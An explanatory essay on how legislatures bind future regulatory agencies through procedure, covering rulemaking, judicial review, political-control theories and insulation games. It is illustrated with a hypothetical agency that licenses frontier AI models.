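# Binding future AI regulators through procedure: how legislatures constrain successor agencies in advance

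## How legislatures delegate to agencies and set their procedures

A regulatory agency is a government body that uses powers delegated by a legislature to make binding rules, grant licences and punish violations in some field. The legislators who create an agency will not run it. Later elections decide who appoints its head, sets its budget and questions its officials, and its staff have opinions of their own. So legislators often specify in the founding law how the agency must make decisions, including whom it must hear, what evidence it must gather, how soon it must act and what reasons it must publish. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied such requirements as a way of holding later officials to the bargain legislators made when they passed the law.

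The *enacting coalition* is the legislators and the executive whose agreement passed the law. A *successor* is whoever later controls the agency, the executive or the legislature, and whose aims may differ from the coalition's. A *procedural constraint* is a legal rule about how an agency must decide rather than what it must decide.

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, change faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Any law on them therefore has to leave much of the detail to an agency, whose leadership will also change. Agencies can be slow too. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates of six months to more than four years for a single federal rule.

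Suppose Congress creates a Frontier Licensing Agency. Its statute forbids any company to release a frontier model without a licence, and requires the agency to refuse a licence if a model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The statute leaves the agency to define "frontier model" and choose the safety tests.

### Why legislatures delegate

Legislatures usually delegate to agencies for their expertise. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), agencies have technical staff who can work out details that Congress cannot, and Congress keeps the power to take the authority back. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of economic theories of bureaucracy, lists more self-interested motives for legislators, including claiming credit and avoiding blame.

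In most of the models that Gersen reviews, delegation is difficult because agencies know more than legislators and often want something different. Rewarding good results and punishing bad ones does not solve this, because a legislature that sees only the results cannot tell a bad decision from bad luck. For example, regulators may require automatic seat belts in good faith, but drivers may disconnect them or drive more aggressively because they feel safer. As a rule of thumb, legislators in these models give an agency more discretion as their own uncertainty about a policy's effects grows relative to the agency's, and less as its aims move away from theirs. Legislators writing a law on frontier AI have a reason to give more discretion, since they know little about what a given safety test will achieve, and a reason to give less, since they cannot know who will be running the agency in ten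 years.

Legislators could leave agencies less discretion by writing a more precise statute, but precise terms become outdated, and only another statute can replace them. When Congress delegates, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a test that courts have applied leniently. Under the newer "major questions doctrine", an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Van Arsdale and Frazier think a definition of frontier AI could in some contexts count as such a matter.

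Procedural requirements give legislatures a middle option between writing precise rules and trusting the agency. Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (2025) argues that judges who cannot tell whether an expert decision is correct can still check whether the agency gave its reasons and considered the whole record. This check does constrain agencies, but only to a limited extent, because a well-advised agency can give respectable reasons for quite different policies. Gersen doubts that even elaborate procedures dictate clear content.

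### Statutes, rules, guidance and enforcement

A *statute* is a law that the legislature passes. In the United States, a new statute ordinarily needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Each is a *veto player*, an actor whose consent is needed to change the law. A *rule*, or regulation, is law that an agency makes under a statute, and a valid rule binds companies and courts as a statute does. For example, the Licensing Agency might issue a rule that defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used in training and specifies the tests developers must run.

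*Guidance* explains how an agency reads the law or how it expects to use its discretion, without binding anyone. A memorandum on what the Licensing Agency's reviewers like to see in a test report would be guidance. An *enforcement action* applies existing law to a particular party, for example by fining a company that released a model without a licence.

The line between rules and guidance matters because agencies can issue guidance without public notice or comment, and it can take effect immediately. An agency head who wants to act quickly therefore has a strong incentive to put into guidance what belongs in a rule. Courts consider whether a document binds private parties or the agency itself, whatever its label, but they reach different conclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026) describes a federal appeals court that refused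 to review a document entitled "Final Guidance" because companies could ignore it without legal consequences. The same court later reviewed an agency's findings because it was clear how the agency would act on them.

A successor can quickly withdraw any policy that an agency can issue quickly. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected a doctrine that some lower courts had used to require agencies to take public comment before changing certain interpretations. A coalition that wants a policy to last therefore has good reason to insist that the agency issue it as a rule rather than an interpretation.

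### Notice-and-comment rulemaking

Federal agencies publish more than 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Most of these rules go through *notice-and-comment rulemaking*, also called informal rulemaking. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out this procedure, which applies unless an agency's own statute provides for a different one. The section fits on a page in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, but courts and presidents have added a good deal to the procedure. The Licensing Agency's rule on testing would go through the following steps.

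1. Staff draft a proposal. If the rule is "significant", they send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that compares it with the president's policies and, where the economic effects are large, examines the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. This step rests on executive orders and not on the APA, so a president can change it alone.
2. The agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice must give the legal authority for the rule and either its proposed terms or a description of the issues.
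3. Anyone interested may send in data, views or arguments. The APA sets no minimum period, and agencies typically allow at least 30 days. Developers would presumably send cost figures, and outside scientists their criticisms of the tests.
4. The agency considers the comments and may revise the proposal. It must answer the significant ones, though not every one. Nor may the final rule differ so much from the proposal that it catches people by surprise; lawyers ask whether it is a "logical outgrowth".
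5. After a second White House review, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose.
6. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a "major" rule, a category that includes rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The agency also sends it to Congress, which can nullify it by a fast-track resolution if the president signs.

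An agency that wants to amend or repeal a rule must generally go through the same procedure again, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview of rulemaking law. This requirement matters to a coalition that worries about successors because a new head of the Licensing Agency could not cancel the testing rule by memorandum. She would have to publish a proposal, take comments from supporters of the old rule, and respond to them.

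Section 553 does not cover military and foreign affairs, or government grants and contracts. An agency may also skip notice and comment for "good cause", where the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO examined 128 major rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 116 were *interim final rules*, which take effect first and receive comments afterwards, and agencies cited good cause for about 71 per cent of them. The pandemic accounted for 55 of the 128 rules. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten a year. So agencies seem to have used the exception sparingly for major rules in normal times, although GAO did not judge whether their reasons were good, and its figures stop on the day the presidency changed in 2025.

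### What formal and hybrid rulemaking add

*Formal rulemaking* resembles a trial. An official or administrative law judge presides, parties present evidence and may cross-examine witnesses, and outsiders may not lobby the decision-makers in private. Whoever proposes the rule bears the burden of proof. Agencies rarely have to use formal rulemaking, because the Supreme Court has held that it is required only where Congress explicitly calls for rulemaking "on the record".

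*Hybrid rulemaking* adds some of these features to notice and comment, or others such as a fuller written record or an economic analysis. Congress passed many hybrid statutes in the 1970s, including the 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast treat that revision as a political choice about who would have influence over the regulator. Designing procedures to give favoured groups more influence is called *deck-stacking*. A hybrid statute might require the Licensing Agency, before changing its testing rule, to hold a public hearing at which developers and independent evaluators could question each other's test results.

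Procedural duties must appear in the statute or in the agency's own regulations. The Supreme Court has consistently refused to let judges add procedures of their own, so a legislative coalition cannot count on sympathetic courts to add later what it left out.

### Judicial review, and who can sue

Procedures bind an agency largely because someone can take the agency to court. Under section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, judges must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", that exceeds the agency's legal authority, or that was taken without following a required procedure. They can also compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

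Courts review most rules under the *arbitrary and capricious* test. The leading case is *State Farm*, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains. A court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. It asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to pass as a difference of expert opinion. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and neither the agency's lawyers nor the judges may supply better ones later.

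*Substantial evidence* is the test courts apply to formal proceedings, and Congress can write it into other statutes. The court reviews the factual record and decides whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence there as enough to support the agency's conclusion. This standard requires much less than proof, but under it the Licensing Agency could not base a finding about a model's dangers on assertion alone.

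Neither test forbids a change of course. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, the Supreme Court held that an agency reversing its policy must give a reasoned explanation but need not show that the new policy is better than the old one. An agency that loses because its explanation was inadequate can often try again with a fuller one, so the loss mainly causes delay. Successors now have less room on questions of law. Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which let a new administration adopt a new reading. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges decide for themselves what the statute means. But where Congress has expressly left a definition to the agency, as the invented statute does with "frontier model", courts check only that the agency stayed within the limits of that grant and that the result is reasonable.

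To sue an agency, a plaintiff needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury that is traceable to the agency's action and that a court ruling would probably remedy. The action must also be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. A developer whose application the Licensing Agency has turned down easily meets these conditions. A citizen who thinks the agency licenses dangerous models often lacks standing, because a general interest in good government does not count as an injury. Courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone, unless the statute gives guidelines for using the enforcement power.

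The law of judicial review therefore favors the companies that an agency regulates. A coalition that fears an overreaching successor gets much of its protection without adding anything to the statute, but one that fears a lax successor has to write in deadlines, enforcement guidelines and perhaps a right to sue. Even with that right, a plaintiff must show an injury.

### Structure, drift and the default

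McCubbins and colleagues distinguish *process*, the rules and standards that apply to an agency's decisions and guide the courts, from *structure*, the allocation of resources and authority. For example, process includes the burden of proof in a licensing case, while structure includes whether the agency has one head or five commissioners, how long they serve, and who controls the budget.

Congress long used agency structure for *insulation*, which means making an agency harder for later officeholders to redirect. The best-known method was to let the president dismiss commissioners only for cause. The U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the justices voted six to three to uphold the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member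 without cause, and overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent. Commissioners at the Licensing Agency would probably serve at the president's pleasure, whatever its statute provided. The case concerned whom a president may dismiss, not how agencies must make decisions, so insulation now depends more on procedure.

Process and structure are both forms of *ex ante* control, which legislators set before the agency acts. They exercise *ex post* control afterwards, through hearings, budget cuts, resolutions of disapproval or new legislation. Much of this depends on *fire alarms*, which are complaints from affected outsiders who notice that the agency has departed from the law. Gersen treats ex ante and ex post control as substitutes, since legislators whose ex post tools are effective and easy to use have less need to restrict an agency in advance and lose the benefit of its expertise. However,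 the coalition that enacts a law may lose access to ex post tools, because whoever holds office at the time controls them.

Policy can drift from the coalition's bargain in two ways. *Bureaucratic drift* happens through the agency's own choices, as when the Licensing Agency's staff, with the same president and Congress still in office, set the computation threshold so high that hardly any model needs a licence. *Coalitional drift*, which Gersen calls legislative drift, happens because a different coalition has taken power. The new majority can use oversight and appropriations to make the agency apply the same statute differently, which *A Race for the Regs* suggests may be easier than repealing it. Drift can also make regulation stricter. A successor might lower the threshold until it caught small developers whom the coalition had meant to leave alone.

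How far procedure guards against either kind depends on the *default*, the legal position if the agency does nothing. If the Licensing Agency fails to decide on an application within 90 days, the statute could treat the licence as granted, or it could keep the model off the market until the agency acts. Every additional hearing, report and comment period makes inaction more likely, and so makes the default more likely to apply. If the default is to grant the licence, heavy procedure for refusing one protects developers from a hostile regulator. If the default is to keep the model off the market, heavy procedure for granting a licence protects the public from a careless regulator, but also delays some safe models.

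## Why legislators use procedure to control agencies

Lawyers have traditionally explained procedures such as public comment and judicial review as ways to reach good decisions and treat people fairly. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) gave a more political explanation. Elected officials delegate to agencies that they have little time to watch, and some of those agencies will not do what the officials want. The officials can respond with oversight after an agency has acted, or prescribe beforehand how it must decide. The three scholars, who often write as McNollgast, argued that well-chosen procedures keep an agency close to the enacting coalition's wishes even when nobody in the coalition is paying attention. Two years later they explained why oversight is not enough.

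### Why correction after the fact fails

Oversight hearings and investigations take up the time of politicians and their staff. But McCubbins and colleagues argue that oversight would often fail even if monitoring were perfect. Once an agency has changed policy, the coalition that passed the original law can restore its bargain only by passing another law. Its members will compare that law with the agency's new policy, which is now the status quo, and some may prefer the new policy to their original bargain.

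An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the strictness of regulation is measured on a scale that starts at 0, and the old policy is at 0. The House would like 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8. Each prefers whichever policy is closer to its own ideal, and each can block a new law. The House will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is, and the Senate and president would accept higher numbers. None of them wants less than 3, so the law must fall between 3 and 6. They settle on 5.

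The agency then moves policy to 7. The House and the Senate want to return to 5, but 7 is one step from the president's ideal of 8 and 5 is three steps away, so the president vetoes any move back toward 5. If the agency moves policy to 10 instead, all three want a correction. Because 10 is two steps from the president's ideal, the president will accept nothing below 6, and nobody wants to go above 8. The new law falls between 6 and 8, depending on who bargains best.

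A lax agency can exploit the same weakness. If it loosens policy to 4, the House will block stricter rules. If it loosens policy to 2, all three will want stricter rules, but the House will not accept anything above 4.

| Agency's policy (illustrative) | Who blocks a return to 5 | What a new law can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | House | Between 3 and 4 |
| 4 | House | Nothing; policy stays at 4 |
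| 7 | President | Nothing; policy stays at 7 |
| 10 | President | Between 6 and 8 |

The original models have two dimensions, how strict regulation is and how much it protects established firms from new ones. Agencies in these models have even more ways to divide a coalition. In one model, a three-member legislature responds to a disobedient agency by passing a new law with a different majority. Both members of the old majority end up worse off than under their first law.

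These models cover a single round. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings can produce more complicated results, and an agency that needs a new budget every year may well be more careful than the example suggests.

A president who gains when the agency moves to 7 still has reason to constrain it, because when the House, the Senate and the president negotiate the law, none of them knows which way the agency will go, and it might go to 4. Without constraints, all three would also spend effort lobbying the agency, much of which would cancel out, and the agency could play them off against each other. McCubbins and colleagues therefore treat procedure as an agreement in which each of the three gives up some chances to cheat the others. Presidents need this agreement less than Congress does, because they can dismiss agency heads and issue executive orders on their own, so the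 theory predicts that Congress will care more about procedure than presidents do.

### How procedure influences an agency in advance

When legislators cannot write a precise statute because the technical facts keep changing, they usually still know whom they want to help. They can use procedure to help those people by controlling the information an agency depends on and by making the agency act slowly and in public.

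An agency must support its decisions with evidence, so whoever supplies the evidence has influence. The imaginary Licensing Agency must rely on developers' reports about their models unless it has its own testing staff to check them. Congress can also fund poorly organised groups to take part, such as academic researchers who could find faults in a test but cannot afford a lawyer for a two-year proceeding. The standard of judicial review also affects developers' influence, because a lenient standard lets the agency act on incomplete evidence, while a strict one requires data that mostly the developers hold. A legislature could therefore give developers a great deal of influence without mentioning them in the statute, by cutting the testing budget, raising the standard of review and funding no one else to participate.

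The burden of proof works the same way. McCubbins and colleagues compare drugs, which a manufacturer had to prove safe before selling them, with chemicals, which stayed on the market unless someone proved them dangerous. When cause and effect are uncertain, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Suppose that no test can yet settle whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. On the same evidence, the Licensing Agency would refuse a licence if the developer had to prove that the model could not help, but grant one if the agency had to prove that it could.

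More elaborate procedures usually help the regulated industry, because companies hold much of the relevant information and have enough at stake to pay for long proceedings. Established companies benefit most, since firms that do not exist yet cannot take part.

Congress can also prevent an agency from controlling the information on a subject by ordering someone else to study it. It can choose which interests are represented in the study group and require the agency to respond to the group's report. If the agency disagrees with the report, its opponents can use the report against it in court.

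Procedure also helps legislators by slowing agencies down. If an agency could change policy overnight, the people who gained from the change would have organised to defend it by the time Congress responded. Notice and comment gives legislators a long warning. The old policy stays in force in the meantime, so the coalition behind it only has to defend what it already has.

The numerical example suggests a limit to this. If the agency proposes to move from 5 to 7, the president already knows the change would be welcome and will not help stop it. McCubbins and colleagues have two answers. The coalition can agree at the outset to slow down every change, before anyone knows who would benefit from which change. Congress can also put many restrictions on agencies into one spending bill, so that a president who dislikes one may still sign for the sake of the others. Both answers seem reasonable,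 but the second works only if Congress can put such a package together when it needs one.

### Mirroring, deck-stacking and autopilot

McCubbins and colleagues expect, first, that legislators who want to protect a bargain will design agency procedures that recreate the politics of the time when the law passed. They call this *mirroring*. Groups that were active in the debate get a place in the agency's process, where each can defend itself against drift. If developers, security officials and consumer groups fought over the Licensing Agency's statute, for example, each might get a seat on its advisory committee. This way, legislators can make sure that the same interests argue about the agency's safety tests in ten years, even though they cannot predict which tests it will consider.

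The coalition can also design procedures that give its own constituents more influence than other groups. A coalition close to the developers might let them cross-examine the agency's experts, while one more worried about catastrophes might reserve half the committee's seats for independent scientists.

The last feature is *autopilot*, meaning that the agency changes its policy as the favoured groups change their minds, without Congress having to pass another law. If established developers came to support stricter testing, perhaps because it kept out competitors, the Licensing Agency would tend to follow them. A group may even lose interest and stop using its procedural advantages. The legislators who granted them will not mind, because on this account they only wanted to please the group. Policy drift is a problem for them only when it harms the constituents of someone in the coalition.

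This arrangement suits organised interests better than it suits the general public. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965, and Mashaw summarises his argument in *Public Law and Public Choice*. Everyone in a large group benefits from a policy whether or not they helped to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Companies with a lot at stake, and professional bodies that already collect dues, overcome this problem more easily. A law meant to prevent rare disasters has millions of beneficiaries, but few of them will read a notice of proposed rulemaking. A coalition that wants to give them influence has to find someone to act for them, and probably has to pay for it.

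### Fire alarms and the need for a sanction

Groups with a place in the process also do much of the monitoring. If the Licensing Agency starts refusing licences on grounds that are not in the statute, developers will notice long before Congress does, and they will complain to their representatives. Fire alarms of this kind require little effort from legislators, who can ignore the agency until someone complains.

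However, an alarm deters an agency only if someone can act on it. In the example, the House and the Senate may hear many complaints when policy moves to 7, but the agency can disregard them as long as the president would veto a correction. Congress can still punish the agency without changing the policy. *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (Asimow 1994) lists hostile hearings, bad publicity, spending restrictions and, at the extreme, removing all the agency's funds. These punishments also hurt the overseers. For example, an agency without money cannot carry out the parts of the law that the coalition still wants.

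Courts provide a sanction that does not require the coalition to reassemble. As Mashaw explains the theory, legislators give citizens and companies procedural rights, enforceable in court, so that these groups will monitor the agency for them. A judge who sets aside the agency's new rule may return policy to 5 even when the legislature could not pass a law to do so. The agency may try again, but starting over takes time and effort, and that prospect should make it more careful the first time.

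Complaints can also be false, and agencies can mislead Congress about what they are doing. According to Asimow, a later article by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins argues that procedures remain useful even then, partly because an agency willing to go through a long and expensive process shows how much it wants the change. Asimow worries that someone who took this argument as advice might require agencies to answer every comment in detail, hold several rounds of hearings and submit their experts to cross-examination, until they could hardly make rules at all.

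### Political control and technical competence

Even procedures that work as the coalition intends can make an agency worse at its job. In *Political Control Versus Expertise*, Bawn (1995) modelled this as a choice between *technical uncertainty* about what a policy will do and *political uncertainty* about what the agency will want to do. A more independent agency can use more of its own knowledge, so its decisions are technically better, but the coalition is less sure whose interests they will serve. Close control makes the agency more predictable, but legislators learn little from it about the effects of its policies.

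In Bawn's model, the coalition chooses how independent the agency will be and what preferences to expect from it, but does not control those preferences exactly. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, describes procedures in the model as setting how much weight the agency gives different groups, which gives the coalition a range of likely agency preferences with an average and a spread. The best design may maximise competence, maximise control, or combine some of each, depending on how serious each kind of uncertainty is.

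For instance, the Licensing Agency's statute could let a panel of independent scientists revise the safety tests every year. The tests would probably keep up with the technology, but the panel might also apply its own views on how much risk is acceptable. Alternatively, the statute could list the tests and require a full hearing before any change. This would make the agency predictable, but it would keep using some tests after they had stopped measuring anything useful.

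### Fairness, foresight and after-the-fact explanation

Asimow thinks most procedure has a simpler explanation. Legislators want rules that are accurate, cheap to produce and acceptable to the people they affect. Notice and comment does fairly well on all three because it brings in data and gives everyone a say without the expense of a trial. It also makes up a little for agency heads being unelected. Asimow found no evidence in the legislative history of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that legislators intended it to make oversight easier. Some of the procedure also came from judges, who read into the Act a duty to respond to significant comments.

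McCubbins and colleagues accept that courts are a major source of procedure and that legislators care about efficiency and individual rights, but they see political control as an additional purpose. They note that Congress has often required more procedure than the courts demanded, and that Congress and successive presidents have ignored official reports recommending less. Both facts fit their theory, although inertia would explain the ignored reports just as well.

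McNollgast and Rodriguez (2008), in *Administrative Law Agonistes*, accept that judges value fairness for its own sake and make procedural law to protect it. Congress often cannot stop them, because a court's decision is safe from reversal for the same reason as an agency's. In the numerical example, a ruling that put policy anywhere between 3 and 8 would survive, since at least one of the three would oppose any change. McNollgast and Rodriguez call this range the "gridlock region". They suggest that courts mostly focus on fairness to individuals and leave the content of economic and social policy to Congress and the president. If they are right, a coalition cannot assume that courts will simply enforce its bargain.

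Legislators may also be unable to foresee what a procedure will do. Notice and comment gives the opponents of a law the same right to participate as its supporters. Asimow argues that it tends to help whichever groups are best organised when the agency proposes a rule, and these may be the groups that opposed the law.

However, the theory requires only modest foresight. Legislators need to predict which interests a procedure will strengthen, not which policies it will produce, and Bawn's model allows for mistakes even in that prediction. There is also some evidence that legislators consider these effects. McCubbins and colleagues found that most attempts to gain a procedural advantage in the 1976 and 1977 debates over air pollution law failed because other legislators saw that they would lose by it.

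That evidence concerns procedures for one agency, and here Asimow partly agrees with the theory. He accepts that Congress sometimes uses hybrid procedures to stack the deck, but he thinks others are concessions to the losing side, which hopes they will burden the agency so much that it does very little. In those cases legislators would still be using procedure for political ends, but to weaken the law rather than protect it. It might be hard to tell from the statute alone which they were doing.

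Sunstein (1990), in *Political Economy, Administrative Law*, makes a more general criticism of explanations of this kind. He agrees with Mashaw that much of this work infers the cause of a law from its effects, and he calls the resulting explanations "plausible stories". A regulatory system may help industry in the eastern states, but this does not show that Congress created it for that purpose. He does not reject the whole approach, and thinks lawyers could learn from it how statutes go wrong and how far some of them are deals between private groups.

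The McNollgast theory is especially open to Sunstein's complaint because it can explain opposite findings. A procedure can count as mirroring if it treats all groups equally and as deck-stacking if it favours some of them. A stable policy can be taken as evidence that the constraint worked, while a changing one can be explained as autopilot. Sunstein notes that legislators may even want less control over an agency if its independence helps them win re-election.

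To test the theory, researchers must predict which groups a procedure will favour and then check whether the agency responds to them. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* did this for a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. During notice and comment, the agency responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to benefit. This result counts against deck-stacking through ordinary notice and comment, although Congress may have influenced the agency by other means. Together with Asimow's evidence on the APA, it suggests that the theory explains procedures written for a particular agency better than general ones.

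Asimow points out that when a group sounds a fire alarm, the legislators who respond are those in office at the time, and they may have opposed the original law. This difficulty matters most for a coalition that expects to lose power. McNollgast and Rodriguez acknowledge that the current Congress may want different things from the one that enacted the law, and that earlier modelers simply assumed courts would enforce the older bargain. They consider it a matter of serious dispute whether courts should do so. Congress may try to stack the deck, they write, but it does not follow that it should "get away with it".

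## When a coalition ties the hands of its successors

McCubbins and colleagues wrote mainly about agencies that disobey the people who created them. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe was more concerned with the next election. A group that wins power can give a new agency almost any structure it likes, but it "does not own what it creates", as Moe put it in a phrase quoted by de Figueiredo in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001). Whoever wins next takes over the agency and may lawfully redirect or weaken it.

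### Why both sides make agencies clumsy

Moe expected winners to prepare for this when they write the statute. Wikisum's *Moe* lists their methods. They put rigid limits on the agency's mandate and on how it makes decisions. They limit the number of political appointees and favour professional staff, who tend to resist political interference. They also oppose provisions for political oversight and prefer court-like procedures that outsiders cannot easily influence.

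These constraints also limit the winners themselves. Suppose a serious accident brings safety groups to power, and they create the Licensing Agency expecting the developers' allies to be back in office within a few years. They may write a list of safety tests into the statute even though the list will soon be out of date, because an agency that can improve the tests can also drop them. Moe thought political uncertainty would lead winners to choose designs they would "never favor on technical grounds alone".

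The losers also shape the agency, because the winners usually have to compromise with them to pass the law. On Moe's account, these opponents want the agency to fail, so they ask for rights to present evidence, to appeal and to delay, and for "objective" assessments of what each decision will do. Both sides hampered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety. Trade unions, unsure who would run it later, added awkward provisions to force it to act, while business obtained a fragmented set of arrangements. Presidents then add more structure because they want to direct the whole bureaucracy from the centre.

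Both an agency's supporters and its opponents favour heavy procedure, so a hearing requirement may come from either side. One clue is how easily politicians can interfere with the agency, since the winning supporters try to prevent interference and opponents want to allow it. If a statute burdened the Licensing Agency with hearings and also made it easy for Congress to interfere with its decisions, the opponents probably had a large part in writing it.

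According to Wikisum, Moe made a version of this argument against McCubbins and colleagues in 1990. In *Power and Political Institutions*, he objected that rational choice theory tends to treat institutions as cooperation that benefits everyone concerned, although many help some people and hurt others who lacked the power to stop them. The two accounts are compatible if the coalition's members agree among themselves and impose the result on everyone else.

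### The trade-off between two kinds of drift

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle published *Administrative Process and Organizational Form as Legislative Responses to Agency Costs* in 1989 as a commentary on the article by McCubbins and colleagues. They argued that more protection against bureaucratic drift means less protection against coalitional drift.

The coalition could keep the Licensing Agency's staff obedient with annual budgets, frequent hearings and a head whom politicians can easily replace, but the next majority would inherit these controls. The coalition could instead give the agency its own income from licence fees and make its leaders hard to remove, as far as the courts allow. The next majority would then have trouble redirecting the agency, but so would the coalition if the staff set the computation threshold too high.

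Scholars disagree about how strict this trade-off is. Procedures that courts enforce may partly avoid it, since a duty to publish evidence binds both the agency's staff and a new agency head. Deadlines may also help. *A Race for the Regs* assumes that Congress delegates more when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because it then has less reason to fear that the president will move the agency away from the bargain. But unified government always ends, and the next coalition then inherits the broad delegation. The article therefore predicts that statutes passed under unified government will make agencies issue rules quickly. A one-year deadline, for example, might get the Licensing Agency's testing rule finished under a friendly president, and a finished rule is harder for a successor to undo.

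### De Figueiredo's two games

Moe treated political uncertainty as a fact of democratic life, but de Figueiredo pointed out that its degree varies. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed continuously from 1955 to 1992, while in the United States control of the government often switched between parties. Moe's main examples of insulation also came from environmentalists and consumer groups, who seldom held power. De Figueiredo built two game-theoretic models to find out what groups with better prospects of holding power would do.

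Both games have two players, the interest groups A and B, and go on indefinitely. In each turn, A holds power with probability g and B with probability 1 − g. The group in power enacts its own programme and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A group gets a benefit of 1 when only its own programme operates, 0 when only its rival's does, and b, between 0 and 1, when both do. A high b means large gains from cooperation. Patience, d, is the value of a benefit next turn as a fraction of its value now.

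In the first game, the *reciprocity game*, neither group can insulate its programme. Each leaves the other's programme alone as long as the other does the same, but after one breach, each overturns the other's programme whenever it can. A group in power can cooperate and receive b every turn, or breach and receive 1 now and 1 in each later turn when it holds power. It cooperates if b is greater than 1 - d(1 - g), where g is its own chance of power. This condition must hold for both groups, and it is harder to meet for the stronger one, which has less to fear from retaliation.

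De Figueiredo drew two propositions from this game:

- Cooperation can last if the gains from it are large enough.
- Cooperation can last under a wider range of conditions as the groups' chances of power become more equal.

With d at 0.9, b must be above 0.55 if the chances are even, and above 0.82 if one group has an 80 per cent chance. Cooperation always requires b to exceed one half, so the two programmes together must be worth more than either alone. They could be if the groups value stable policy, or if each cares most about a different part of policy.

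De Figueiredo concludes that uncertainty supports cooperation, but he defines uncertainty as closeness to a 50–50 chance, and his own comparison suggests that equality matters more. If the groups took turns in power on a fixed schedule, b would have to exceed only about 0.53, because punishment would follow a breach at once.

The second game, the *insulation game*, adds a choice. The first time each group holds power, it may insulate its programme. Its rival can then never overturn the programme, but the group receives only a share, a, of the usual benefit. A low a means that insulation is expensive, perhaps because the agency has to spend much of its time on hearings. The game yields two more propositions:

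- If insulation is cheap, both groups insulate. If its cost is moderate, only one does, and if it is very expensive, neither does.
- As the groups' chances become more equal, there are more conditions under which both insulate and more under which neither does, and fewer under which only one does.

When only one group insulates, it is the one with the poorer electoral prospects.

### A worked case

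A simplified case shows why. In it, each side overturns the other's unprotected programme whenever it can, and the rival's programme does no harm while it operates. Group A is in power now and has a 20 per cent chance of power in every later turn. It has a patience of 0.9, so a benefit of 1 in every future turn is worth 9 to it today.

Without insulation, A gets 1 now and can expect 0.2 in each later turn, which is worth 1 + (9 × 0.2), or 2.8. With insulation, A gets the share a in every turn, including this one, which is worth 10a. A therefore does better with insulation if a is above 0.28. A group with a 50 per cent chance would expect 5.5 without insulation, so it would need a share above 0.55 to benefit. At 80 per cent, the figures are 8.2 and 0.82. In general, insulation is better for the group if a exceeds 1 - d(1 - g).

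So a group that seldom wins should accept an agency that delivers less than a third of what it could, while a group that usually wins should refuse to give up even a fifth of what the agency could deliver.

| Chances of power | Neither insulates | Only the weaker group insulates | Both insulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | a below 0.55 | Never | a above 0.55 |
| 20% and 80% | a below 0.28 | a between 0.28 and 0.82 | a above 0.82 |

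This condition is the same as the one for cooperation, with a in place of b. In both cases, a group gives up part of its benefit now in return for a steady one later. But cooperation needs the stronger group's consent, whereas a weak group can insulate on its own as soon as it has power.

The simplified case leaves out the harm that rival programmes do to each other. In de Figueiredo's full game, an insulated programme is worth less whenever the rival's programme is also operating. If that halves the benefit and the rival does not insulate, the three thresholds rise to about 0.44, 0.71 and 0.90. The simplified case also rules out restraint, which might make insulation unnecessary, and it gives neither side much reason to overturn the other's programme, since that programme does them no harm.

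Even the full game is simplified. A group's chance of holding power never changes, however badly a programme performs. The agency has no aims of its own, so bureaucratic drift cannot occur. Insulation is permanent and always works, although de Figueiredo reports similar results when it lasts for a limited number of turns. If American procedures only delay a successor, they are worth less to a weak group than these thresholds suggest.

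De Figueiredo presents the results as a correction to Moe, but much of the disagreement depends on how uncertainty is defined. If it means a group's own risk of losing power, the games support Moe, because a greater risk makes insulation more attractive. But the games count against the idea that fear of losing power makes agencies inefficient in general, because groups that usually win also create agencies and have little reason to burden them. Agencies created by weak groups will perform worse, which may make those groups look incompetent and help keep them weak.

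### Evidence from radio, tariffs and the states

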